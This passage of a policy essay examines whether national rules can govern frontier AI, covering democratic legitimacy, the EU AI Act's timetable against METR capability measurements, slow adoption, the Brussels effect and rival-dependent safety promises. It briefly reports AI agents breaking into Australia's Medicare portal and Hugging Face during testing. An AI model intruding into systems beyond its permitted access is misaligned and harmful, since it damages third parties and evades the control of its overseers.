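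At the Security Council, though, China's ambassador defended every country's right to choose its own AI technology and warned against powers seeking "digital hegemony," according to ABC News' *Tech leaders to UN* (2026). China and the United States can sound rather alike on sovereignty. Democracies could also form a body of their own, but it would leave out China, the second-largest producer of frontier AI. A ban on AI-designed biological weapons would achieve little without China, but democracies can agree on rules for surveillance or political speech without it.

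### People who have no vote

The main reply to all these objections is that national rules leave many citizens without a voice too. No Australian could vote for the American legislators who might have regulated OpenAI's internal testing before one of its agents broke into the Medicare portal. In New Delhi Kratsios said that a billion people, more than three quarters of them outside the United States, use the leading American AI platforms. He meant this as evidence of American success, but it also means that some 750 million people rely on products whose makers answer mainly to a government they didn't elect.

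Democratic theorists disagree about who is entitled to a say in a decision. Under Dahl's criteria, the people who must obey a decision are entitled to a say in it. A broader principle extends this to everyone the decision affects, including the Australians. Taken literally, the broader principle is unworkable for frontier AI because it would require a worldwide electorate, which Dahl thought impossible. A modest version requires only that governments represent the people affected and learn of a danger in time to object.

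Keohane and his co-authors describe international agreements as a trade in which citizens give up some control over their own country's policies and gain some over other countries'. For Australia, which has no frontier developer, this is a very good trade. The United States would give up much more, although American voters would gain some influence over Chinese laboratories. That difference may explain the two countries' positions better than their views on democracy do. Citizens also gain this influence only through their governments, so people in the United Arab Emirates, who don't choose theirs, would gain little.

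### Technical bodies

States have already built international bodies that don't replace national parliaments. The article in IPS Journal gives several examples, some from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies. Governments created the International Energy Agency soon after the oil shocks of the 1970s, and the Financial Action Task Force in 1989 to fight money laundering.

The OECD's anti-bribery convention shows how such a body can check on countries without writing their laws. Technical experts assess each country, and the members approve the assessment by "consensus minus one," so the country being assessed can't block it. Under a principle called functional equivalence, countries may use different laws as long as the results are comparable. Parliaments still write their own laws, but they can't hide it when those laws don't work. Such a body would also answer Kratsios's objection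 about understanding, since its first task would be to hire people who understand the technology.

These bodies can also weaken voters' control, the problem that worried Dahl. The Financial Action Task Force publicly lists countries with weak controls, including non-members, and banks then treat those countries with caution. A small state may change its law to get off the list even if its voters never wanted the change.

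Agreements that large states dislike can unravel. In 2021 the OECD brokered a global minimum corporate tax of 15 per cent, but it unravelled after Trump returned to office and withdrew the United States. American voters had elected a president who could take them out, which supports the claim that membership rests on consent, but voters elsewhere lost much of the policy's benefit without any say. AI also lacks a ready-made set of officials to send to an international body. The Basel Committee on banking works because its members do roughly the same job at home, but few countries have an AI ministry, and according to IPS Journal none of these ministries can investigate or punish companies.

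### Where the objection is strong and where it is weak

Gartzke and Naoi mention limiting the damage by confining international bodies to work that benefits everyone and creates few winners and losers. The table compares the kinds of rules that governments and companies have discussed by this criterion, by who makes the final decision, and by how easily voters can reverse it.

| Kind of rule | What voters would give up | Force of the objection |
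|---|---|---|
| Reporting incidents to other governments | Almost nothing, since each government decides how to respond | Very weak |
| Narrow bans, such as on AI-designed biological weapons | A freedom that hardly anyone wants | Weak |
| Common tests of what models can do | Some control over what counts as dangerous | Weak if each country sets its own limits |
| Capability thresholds fixed in a treaty | The ability to correct a mistake quickly | Fairly strong |
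| A global body that licenses or stops models | The final decision on what developers may release | Strong |
| Common rules on what models may say | Choices about free speech | Very strong |

American officials already accept much of what is listed at the top of this table. Nextgov's *US opposes global AI standards but sees value coordinating on 'real-world harms'* (2026) reports that Jacob Helberg, a senior State Department official, sees "potential benefits" in coordinating with allies on certain security threats. Yeni Şafak's *US envoy warns against AI 'throttle' amid China rivalry* reports that Mike Waltz, the US ambassador to the UN, suggests narrow guardrails with China on nuclear weapons systems and human oversight of military command.

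Incident reporting can even strengthen voters' control. Australians could hardly judge how their government handled the Medicare intrusion while the government itself didn't know about it. But the reports have to be published for this to happen, because voters learn nothing from reports that officials share only with one another.

The Finnish-Norwegian call asks governments to explore an institution whose effect on voters' control would depend on its powers. If it could only call a meeting when a model crossed a capability threshold, each government would still answer to its own voters for what it did next. Some dangers might not leave time for a meeting and separate national decisions, and then the institution would need the power to order a pause. Parliaments could grant that power in advance for a few years at a time, so that it lapses unless they vote to renew it.

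## Whether rules lag behind AI's effects or only behind its capabilities

Whether shared rules are worth what voters would give up for them depends partly on how far existing law has fallen behind. The erosion argument starts from the claim that AI capabilities grow faster than governments make rules. But AI affects most people when someone uses it on them, as when an employer screens their job applications, and a record-breaking laboratory model may change little for them until a company builds it into a product. A law can therefore trail the best models by years and still arrive in time for many of their effects. The EU's AI Act is a good test because it is the most comprehensive AI law in force and its timetable is public.

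### The AI Act, date by date

The EU's AI Act sorts AI by risk. It bans a few practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment. For high-risk uses, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing, it will require providers to manage risks, keep records and allow for human oversight. Companies that supply general-purpose models must document them. If a model poses "systemic risk", its developer must also test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a threshold the European Commission can change without going through the full legislative process.

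A company that uses a banned practice can be fined 7 per cent of its worldwide turnover. For providers of general-purpose models the limit is 3 per cent or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (August 2026). The Commission can also demand information, send in outside experts, order changes and, as a last resort, take a model off the EU market.

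| Date | Step | Months since the proposal |
|---|---|---|
| April 2021 | The Commission proposes the Act | 0 |
| May 2024 | Member states give final approval | 37 |
| August 2025 | Duties begin for providers of general-purpose models | 51 |
| 2 August 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties | 63 |
| 2 December 2027 | Duties begin for high-risk uses (originally August 2026) | 79 |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties begin for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) | 87 |

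The two postponements come from the Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026).

The European Commission proposed the AI Act a year and a half before ChatGPT was released. The drafters had software such as face recognition in mind, and legislators later reworked the text to cover general-purpose models, according to the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3, citing The New York Times.

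### How far the models moved meanwhile

If the length of task that AI can complete doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(L/D) over a regulatory lag of L months. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) estimated that this length had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The EU took 63 months from proposing the AI Act to being able to enforce its rules on general-purpose models. With a doubling time of seven months, task length would grow by a factor of 2⁹, or 512, over that period.

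The authors work at METR, a Californian non-profit that tests AI models. METR (2026) updates the estimate, giving a doubling time of 196.5 days over the whole record and 130.8 days (about 4.3 months) since 2023.

| Doubling time | Where it comes from | Multiple over 63 months |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months | Original estimate, 2019 to early 2025 | 512 |
| 196.5 days | Newer set of tasks, whole record | About 870 |
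| 130.8 days | Newer set of tasks, since 2023 | About 26,000 |
| 107 days | Lower end of the uncertainty range for the 130.8-day figure | About 250,000 |

The third row's figure is too high because it applies the faster pace to 2021 and 2022 as well. Using a doubling time of seven months for the 20 months before 2023 and 4.3 months for the 43 months after gives about 7,400. That is probably the fairest single figure, but it is unreliable because the plausible answers differ by a factor of several hundred.

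The choice of unit matters even more. *The closing window for AI governance*, by the Brussels think tank CFG, combines estimates of growth in training computation and algorithmic efficiency into an effective gain of 12 to 15 times a year. Over 63 months, that compounds to between 460,000 and 1.5 million times. All these figures show that the models changed enormously while the EU legislated, but they don't measure how much worse the law became.

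### What the multiple leaves out

METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and records how long each takes. It then runs an AI agent on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the human time. The model's "time horizon" is the task length at which that chance is 50 per cent. A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult a task is for people, and the agent usually finishes much faster.

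A model with a two-hour time horizon can still fail some two-hour tasks. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

The estimates for single models are also rough. METR (2026) put the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a range from 1 hour 49 minutes to more than 20 hours. By May 2026 METR was warning that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

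The 26,000-fold growth in task length does not measure AI's impact. It starts from a tiny base. If the best model of April 2021 could manage tasks that take a person five seconds, growth by that factor brings the length to about 36 hours. The tasks come mostly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a computer can check the answers. METR compares its two-hour tasks to what a new hire without background knowledge could do in two hours, whereas most jobs depend on other people and on goals that no program can score. A 50 per cent success rate is also too low for many purposes, such as calculating drug doses in a hospital.

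The time a task takes an expert also doesn't measure how dangerous the task is. Finding one flaw in a widely used program may take an afternoon and threaten millions of people, while a month's work on an accounting system threatens hardly anyone. The harm a model does depends on which tasks it can do, who has access to it and what safeguards are in place.

Some laws also go out of date faster than others. A training-compute threshold becomes outdated as developers find other ways to improve their models, but a ban on scoring citizens by their social behaviour applies equally to models from 2021 and 2026. The multiple would be the same for both laws.

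### The pace at Anthropic

Recent evidence suggests the doubling time may be getting shorter. From 12 August to 29 October 2026, METR staff worked inside Anthropic, using internal data and about fifteen interviews. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not surprise them.

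The main evidence is an index that combines many benchmark results. On it, Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. The figure is only 1.4 when METR includes models from all developers. METR suggests this gap may exist because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because the company tunes its models less to benchmarks than others do.

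METR is confident that faster growth in training computation did not cause the speed-up. It guesses that AI's help with research accounts for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). In informal polls, Anthropic's employees estimated that the newest model let them work up to 12 times faster. METR treated this as very weak evidence, partly because one person's gain in speed doesn't carry over to a whole company. METR also warns that the index covers tasks that are easy to check, and that progress from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, which would make the recent speed-up look larger. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, wrote that many of the conclusions match his own but that it is "hard to say exactly how much" AI speeds up the research (Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI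 development amid slowdown calls*).

Doubling the pace halves the doubling time D, which squares the multiple. For a law that takes one year, the multiple is about 7 at a doubling time of 4.3 months and about 48 if that time halves. This is only an illustration, because the benchmark index and the time horizon are different scales, but it explains why a modest-sounding speed-up worries lawmakers.

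Governments also learn of such changes late and in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the ground that it could help other developers. The public therefore has to trust METR's judgement. In a companion paper, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees with the company that the catastrophic risks from its models of 15 July were low, but considers it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. METR published that opinion on 5 November, nearly four months later, which is most of a doubling by the formula's measure.

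### Tasks that nobody can check automatically

The pace of progress is much less clear where success is a matter of judgement. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 20 November 2026) presents METR's newer measurements, which add much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI, none of which METR's researchers considered useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), summarising MIT Technology Review, reports that newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 have nonetheless moved from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" on the design task within a year.

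OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) measures the company's agents on its own researchers' work, which is messier than a benchmark. It estimates that between March and October the agents' success rate rose from 23 to 46 per cent on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13 to 35 per cent on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79 per cent of the time at monitoring training runs, but 25 per cent of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users.

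Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, uses such company data to argue that METR's chart and the forecasts built on it greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real work, and that the gap is widening. He is right that they exaggerate, since agents would hardly be failing at half of the two-to-four-hour tasks if the benchmark trend carried straight over to OpenAI's offices. His case that the gap is widening is weaker. In October the agents did better on four-to-eight-hour tasks than they had in March on tasks half as long, so the length they could manage at a given, fairly low success rate more than doubled in seven months. Naam's comparison uses an 80 per cent success rate, at which progress was slower. His figure should matter more to an employer who needs reliable work, but a regulator worried about what an agent might occasionally manage should care more about progress at the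 lower rate.

### Effects that wait for adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two computer scientists then at Princeton, made the best-known case for patience in their essay *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They use "normal" to include technologies as important as electricity and the internet. They argue that a technology affects society through a chain of steps. Researchers find a method, companies turn it into products, people learn to use the products, and organisations rearrange their work around them. Each step has its own speed, and the last is usually the slowest. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned buildings and jobs to suit them, which took decades.

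Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption to be slowest where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a tool for predicting sepsis that looked accurate in its maker's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. Failures like this make doctors and their regulators cautious. If they are right, there is plenty of time to shape AI's effects, and hospital managers, employers, trade unions, courts and local officials can all help do so. Narayanan and Kapoor also oppose restricting advanced AI to a few trusted companies, because they think that would concentrate power. They prefer policies that make society more resilient to misuse and accidents.

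*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) calls a broad family of similar views the "replacement doctrine". Its supporters expect AI to take over many human tasks without overturning the existing economic and political order. Supporters of the other two doctrines expect either that the first country to build superintelligence will dominate the rest or that humanity will lose control of it. In either case, slow adoption by hospitals and insurers would hardly matter.

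The figures for 2026 mostly support Narayanan and Kapoor. About a quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau data in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026), although the share is above 60 per cent in computing and publishing. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 per cent of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 per cent use it daily. In McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), 37 per cent of companies reported any effect on operating profit, unchanged from the previous survey. The economist Jason Furman calls the signs of productivity gains "debatable and not large" in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (November 2026). By contrast, at the recent pace measured by METR, the length of task that models can complete grows about sevenfold in a year.

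Employment is starting to shift in at least one industry. Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (October 2026) puts global call centre employment 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak. In the middle-income countries it studied, half of the workers who left found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay. But the Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 more workers in contact centres and business processing in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (November 2026). A 5 per cent fall in under three years is painful for the workers affected, but it leaves governments time to extend unemployment insurance or pay for training, if they choose to.

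Most of these numbers are American, and a firm that has bought one chatbot licence may count as a user just like one that has rebuilt its whole business around AI. They also cover only past adoption, which may not predict future adoption. A tool that fails half the time may find few buyers, but many firms could adopt it at once when it becomes reliable enough. Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that habits, liability and staff training would still slow the firms down.

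Existing law causes some of the delay in adopting AI. A company can't sell diagnostic software to hospitals without meeting the rules for medical devices, and a bank that refuses a loan must obey credit laws whether a clerk or a model made the decision. Slow adoption in these areas therefore partly reflects influence that governments already have. The delay could shrink if governments relaxed those rules to help their industries compete.

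AI developers adopt AI faster than anyone else. The median OpenAI researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day in October at list prices, up 62 per cent in a month. AI speeds up AI research because the staff are experts, the work is mostly software, and no outside regulator has to approve a new tool. The usual obstacles to adoption are therefore weakest in the industry that determines how quickly AI improves for everyone else.

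### Effects that need no adoption

Some effects of AI reach people who never adopted it. Neither Hugging Face nor Australia's Medicare portal had chosen to use the agents that broke into them. AI research on cryptography also affects people who don't use AI. In *AI #197*, thezvi reports that early in December 2026, three US government bodies and, separately, a group of large technology companies urged a rapid move to encryption that can resist quantum computers. A small bank that has never bought an AI product now has to replace its encryption.

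In such cases slow adoption makes things worse. An attacker needs to find a weakness only once, but the defence has to spread through every bank, hospital and ministry at the slow pace Narayanan and Kapoor describe. Their preference for resilience still makes sense, because better defences would help no matter who found the weakness. But resilience takes years to build, so a government would have to begin before it knew exactly what it was defending against.

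The AI Act generally exempts research and testing that a company carries out before releasing a model in Europe, so the Hugging Face intrusion, which happened during testing, fell into a grey area. When legislators wrote the exemption, they could reasonably assume that a laboratory test would affect only the laboratory. This is a real example of the pacing problem, but a stricter compute threshold would not have helped, because the gap comes from the law's scope.

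### How Narayanan and Kapoor answer their critics

The main objection to the slow-adoption view is that AI able to do its own research would break the historical pattern. Narayanan and Kapoor replied in November 2025 in *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, which they wrote with several forecasters who expect superintelligence soon. Both sides agreed that AI will behave as a normal technology until developers build something like "strong AGI", a system able to match people at essentially all intellectual work. They also agreed that such a system would not be normal if it arrived and spread in the near future. They therefore disagree largely about whether and when it will come.

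Kapoor, an incoming professor at Berkeley, also responded to METR's November 2026 results. He welcomed the more creative tests, was not surprised that models do worse on open-ended tasks, and said that a fuller understanding needs much more work. His reply fits the results on judgement but doesn't address the report on Anthropic, which found a faster pace on tasks that computers can check. If most AI research consists of such tasks, the pace could keep rising even while models remain poor at choosing what to study. METR found no major bottleneck that would stop progress over the next twelve months, although it isn't confident of that.

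Recent evidence from inside AI developers somewhat supports the critics, while evidence from the wider economy somewhat supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Both views can hold for several years, as long as a few companies advance quickly and everyone else takes time to catch up.

### How much of the lag governments chose

The EU can legislate quickly. Around the turn of 2026, users of xAI's chatbot Grok produced large numbers of sexualised images of real people. Legislators responded by adding a ban on "nudification" apps to the Digital Omnibus, which the Commission had proposed in November 2025 for other reasons. The amendment became law about eight months after that proposal, and the ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying* (December 2026). The lag from the proposal to the ban's application was a little over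 twelve months, and the capability multiple was about 7.

The ban was an easy case because the victims were identifiable, everyone understood the harm, and few respectable companies wanted to defend the product. Legislators were also forbidding a use, so they didn't need to understand how the models worked. Rules on hiring software or frontier models have none of these advantages. Still, the ban shows that European institutions don't always need years to act, and it is evidence against CFG's prediction that the AI Act would be difficult to amend.

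The same amendment postponed the duties for high-risk uses by 16 months and those for high-risk AI in products by 12. No advance in AI forced these delays. Antena 3 attributes the slow implementation to changed priorities and to fears that regulation would weaken Europe against the United States and China. Staff and money were also short. The Commission's AI safety unit has about 40 people, and the 60-member scientific panel that advises on frontier models was not appointed until June 2026, two years after the Act. The aim was to pass the law and think about implementation later, according to Gabriele Mazzini, one of the Act's main authors, who left the Commission in 2024.

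Of the 63 months, negotiators spent 37 on the text, including some on models that had not existed when they started. The other 26 were a waiting period they wrote into the law so that companies and regulators could prepare. A government could have shortened the waiting period without knowing more about AI, though with 40 people it might have had little capacity to enforce the law.

Fear of acting alone seems to lie behind some of these choices. Ursula von der Leyen, the Commission's president, discussed AI with senior officials at a meeting near Brussels on 4 September 2026. They have since been asking whether tighter rules would bring economic and geopolitical disadvantages if other countries didn't adopt them too, but have reached no conclusion. The officials are themselves raising the second step of the erosion argument. The first step is therefore blamed for too much of the delay, since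 delay caused by fear of competitors would continue even if AI stopped improving.

India, Japan, Australia, Canada and Kenya have chosen a light approach to regulation or prefer to wait and see, and many countries are waiting for Washington and Beijing to lead. Darren Jones, a British MP who worked on technology policy in Keir Starmer's government, gives a more structural explanation, which is that governments think in years and are not organised to keep up in weeks or months. The nudification ban suggests that this is a habit governments can break when voters are angry enough.

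Delaying the rules weakens protection even where adoption is slow. High-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin are mostly exempt until their makers significantly change the design. An employer that installs a screening tool in 2027, before the new deadline, may therefore keep using it for years under the old rules, and the applicants it rejects will have less protection than those who apply to a firm that waited.

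## Whether one country or bloc can govern AI alone

The second step of the erosion argument is that a state acting alone takes on a greater burden than it can bear. The burden depends on the rule. Employers can't easily move their offices and staff abroad to escape a rule on AI in hiring, but a rule on how a laboratory trains its models applies to a company that may be on another continent. The table sorts rules by how much protection a country's residents would still have if every other country ignored the rule.

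| Rule | Whom it binds | Protection if no other country follows |
|---|---|---|
| AI in hiring, policing, schools and credit | Employers, police, schools and banks at home | Nearly full |
| Labels on AI-generated text and images | Companies selling AI at home | Partial, because unlabelled material arrives from abroad |
| Safety tests before a model goes on sale | Developers selling at home | Partial, because people elsewhere can turn an untested model against residents |
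| Limits on training and internal testing | Laboratories at home | Almost none in a country without frontier laboratories |
| Limits on weapons-related abilities | Developers at home and those selling there | Very little, because one careless developer anywhere is enough |

*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) examines the rules of twenty jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, including the EU, Britain, India and Brazil. These jurisdictions prohibit particular uses of AI systems nearly four times as often as they prohibit particular capabilities. Outside the EU, none legally requires developers to evaluate their models, and ten of the twenty have no binding rule on general-purpose AI in force.

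Financial regulators have achieved the most with the least new law. Four financial documents contain 15 of the 55 enforceable provisions that Schwab and colleagues found outside legislation. These regulators already supervise banks and receive their incident reports, so they can treat AI as a new cause of a familiar harm. But a duty to report fraud does not cover serious model failures that cause no fraud.

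Other harms depend on how a model is developed. A model's training data and safety tuning determine whether it can produce sexual images of children, but people can generate the images wherever the model is available. A country can punish residents who generate them and companies that sell the tools, but it may be unable to make a foreign developer remove the ability.

### When one market sets the rule for others

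A large market can sometimes change a product everywhere. The Brussels effect, a term from the legal scholar Anu Bradford, is the spread of EU rules beyond the EU because firms find it cheaper to follow one standard. Siegmann and Anderljung (2022), in *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, separate a de facto effect, in which companies change what they sell abroad, from a de jure effect, in which other governments copy the law. They expect the de facto effect when

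- the market is too large for firms to abandon
- its rules are stricter than those elsewhere
- its regulators can write workable rules and enforce them
- customers keep buying even if compliance makes the product dearer or worse
- separate versions for different regions are expensive.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer makes a profit of 100, of which 20 comes from the EU. A new EU rule reduces its profit by some percentage in each market where it follows the rule. The developer can follow the rule everywhere, make a separate European version, or leave the EU.

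| EU rule | Cost where applied | Extra cost of a separate version | Total cost: apply everywhere | Total cost: separate version | Total cost: leave | Cheapest choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels on output | 4% | 5 | 4 | 5.8 | 20 | Apply everywhere |
| Longer tests before release | 10% | 5 | 10 | 7 | 20 | Separate, later European release |
| Different training | 30% | 25 | 30 | 31 | 20 | Leave |

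Companies adopt the label worldwide because it is cheap to follow and awkward to switch off in most of the world. The tests delay only the European release. The training rule is the most ambitious of the three, and Europe loses the product because its market is too small to make companies comply.

Writers disagree about whether separate versions of an AI model are expensive. Schwab and colleagues summarise Joel Christoph's argument that AI differs from data protection. To comply with the GDPR, the EU's privacy law, companies rebuilt their systems for storing and processing data, and then had no reason to keep weaker systems elsewhere. With AI, a company can use the same model in every country and change only the paperwork, giving Europeans full documentation and everyone else the minimum. Christoph makes an exception for frontier models, where reducing risk may require changes to the model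 itself. Another writer in the survey, Iradukunda, expects the EU's code of practice to become the worldwide standard among its signatories, because its safety measures apply to the model.

### What developers changed

The code of practice, published in July 2025, is a voluntary document that developers can follow to show that they comply with the AI Act. It has chapters on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The safety and security chapter matters only for the most advanced models. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety and security chapter. No Chinese developer is on the list, and Meta declined to sign, according to Bertuzzi's *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (2025).

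Meta must still obey the AI Act, but it has to prove its compliance by some means other than the code. Signatories can expect less scrutiny and smaller fines, Bertuzzi reports, and the US administration accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign. However, *The EU AI Act* (2026), by the law firm Slaughter and May, points out that under the code's own terms, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance.

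Signing could help regulators outside the EU. Signatories with the most advanced models have to write a safety report that explains how they evaluated the model and assessed its risks. Christoph (2026) writes in *The EU's Real AI Leverage* that they can write this report for Europe alone or in a form that other regulators can also interpret and accept. In the second case, a regulator in Nairobi could use a report that only the EU had the power to require.

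One European rule has already changed a product worldwide. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Act has required AI providers to put machine-readable marks on generated content. Anthropic signed a separate EU code on such marking, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic starts marking all of Claude’s output worldwide*. Its new Claude models embed hidden patterns in the text they write, and Anthropic applies the marks "wherever Claude is offered, worldwide." Siegmann and Anderljung had seen only a modest chance that companies would label AI content outside Europe, and thought they would do so because removing the labels looked dishonest. Slaughter and May suggests a more practical reason, that running a separate version of a model for each region takes a great deal of computing power.

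Axios' *Anthropic's text watermarks signal new front in AI detection* (2026) reports that heavy rewriting may remove the watermarks, and that they may appear on text that a person wrote and Claude only proofread. Many users were angry that the technique slightly affects which words the model chooses. The Americans among them were objecting to an EU law that their own representatives had no part in making, so the complaint that foreign rules reduce voters' influence applies to the Brussels effect as well as to treaties.

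### What Europeans had to wait for

Moving out of Europe could free a developer from rules on training, but not from the AI Act's rules on products sold in Europe. If European rules are too costly, it is easier to release a product there late or not at all.

GovAI's *Delays to Frontier AI in the EU and UK* covers 375 releases of language models by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic between June 2018 and May 2026. Compared with the United States, the companies delayed or withheld 11 per cent of these releases in the EU and 7 per cent in Britain. Meta did so most often, with about 26 per cent in the EU. The longest gap in access to the best model available lasted 71 days, when Europeans could not use the web version of Claude 3 Opus, although software companies in the EU could build on the model from the first day.

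The researchers found 68 cases and tentatively attributed 56 of them mainly to regulation. Most involve data protection law, especially on training with personal data. They found no strong evidence that the AI Act delayed anything, though its duties on general-purpose models applied only during the last ten months of their data, and the Commission could not yet enforce them. They relied on public sources, and companies may prefer to blame a regulator when a product is not ready.

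Although Britain and the EU have broadly similar data protection laws, there is a four-point gap between them. The researchers attribute it to the EU's tougher enforcement and its slower guidance on how the rules apply to language models. The EU could speed up its guidance without waiting for any other country to act.

The delays have also become rarer. In January 2025, the Centre for European Reform's *If the “Brussels effect” fades in tech markets* described technology firms as increasingly withholding services from Europeans. GovAI found no publicly released model that the four companies delayed or withheld in Europe in the first five months of 2026. It thinks American national security policy may now be the greater barrier, since a US order took Fable 5 away from Europeans in June. For the frontier models in this sample, regulating alone has restricted Europeans' access modestly, and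 less than depending on Washington has.

### Few copies of the AI Act

Other governments have copied the AI Act less than its supporters hoped. Chatham House finds that the Brussels effect has yet to appear in AI, and that many likely imitators have turned away from hard regulation or sought deals with Washington and Beijing. The study behind *Burying the Brussels Effect*, published by the American think tank CEPA, found that Peru had passed laws resembling the Act and that only Canada and Brazil were drafting similar frameworks. Slaughter and May calls the record mixed and notes that South Korea sorts AI uses by risk much as the EU does.

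Schwab and colleagues identify bills in Kenya, Nigeria, Brazil and Chile that would require developers to assess risks, evaluate models and report incidents. None of the four has become law. The bills would require more than Japan or Singapore asks of developers, although both countries have larger AI industries. A country with little AI industry has less to lose from strict rules, but its smaller market gives it less power to enforce them.

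Even similar laws may not cover the same models. South Korea's threshold is 10²⁶ training operations, ten times the EU's, and a model must also be state of the art and meet a test of severity. The developer of a model trained with 5 × 10²⁵ operations therefore has extra duties in Europe but none under the Korean rule. *Brussels effect or experimentalism?* (Crum, 2025) compares the Brussels effect with experimentalist governance, a theory that treats the AI Act as one of several approaches that can inform one another. This theory may better describe what has happened so far, but it also means that no second large market is reinforcing the EU's demands on developers.

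### Why Europe postponed its rules

If competition in AI makes it too damaging for one bloc to regulate alone, the EU's postponement of its high-risk rules should show it. Some leaders did raise this concern. French president Emmanuel Macron warned in 2025 that if the Americans and Chinese had all the leading companies, Europe might have the best regulations in the world and nothing to regulate, according to Antena 3. Silicon Continent's *Why is the AI Act so hard to kill?* reports that Mario Draghi, the former Italian prime minister, wanted to pause the high-risk rules. It adds that in one year American companies produced 40 large foundation models, Chinese companies 15 and European companies three.

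American officials and companies pushed in the same direction. According to World Commerce Review's *Europe's regulatory double bind*, Reuters reported in November 2025 that the Commission had proposed the delay after resistance from large technology firms, and US commerce secretary Howard Lutnick linked tariff relief to changes to Europe's digital rules. In April 2026 Jacob Helberg of the State Department blamed the Digital Markets Act for "90 percent of issues" in cooperation on AI. His remark is weak evidence about the AI Act because it came five months after the proposed delay and concerned a competition law.

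The Commission also had a practical reason to postpone the high-risk rules. In September 2026, Slaughter and May found that the technical standards meant to tell companies how to comply were "still nowhere to be seen." Identical laws in the United States and China would have removed Macron's worry and probably most of the tariff threat, but they would not have produced the standards, and large companies would still have lobbied for more time. Race pressure therefore explains part of the postponement, but the Commission would probably have needed some delay anyway.

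### Promises that depend on rivals

Developers face similar pressure from one another. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitments to pause even if competitors carried on. Critics who signed a November statement cited this when they called Anthropic "not a safe AI company," according to The Next Web's *Nobel and Turing winners sign statement calling Anthropic unsafe before IPO* (November 2026).

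The decision is consistent with the claim that slowing down alone would put any developer at too great a disadvantage. But a company planning to sell shares also has a simpler commercial motive to drop a promise that could halt its main product. Only a binding rule on all frontier developers would show which motive matters more, and none exists yet.

In the two-country game with the smaller prize, a conditional promise makes sense because each country wants to be strict only if the other is. But everyone may end up waiting for someone else to act first. If Anthropic will pause when OpenAI does, and OpenAI when Google does, all three can keep their word without any of them pausing. Such promises become useful when an outsider can check what each company is doing and tell the others.

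Some developers limit their models' abilities even when rivals may not. Moonshot, the Chinese company behind the Kimi models, removed material on cyberattacks from the training data of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released on 23 October 2026. This lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (October 2026). The model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor, which scored 33 per cent.

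### Models that anyone can download

On 4 November Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. A month later the model led all open-weight models on an index run by the testing company Artificial Analysis, according to Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026).

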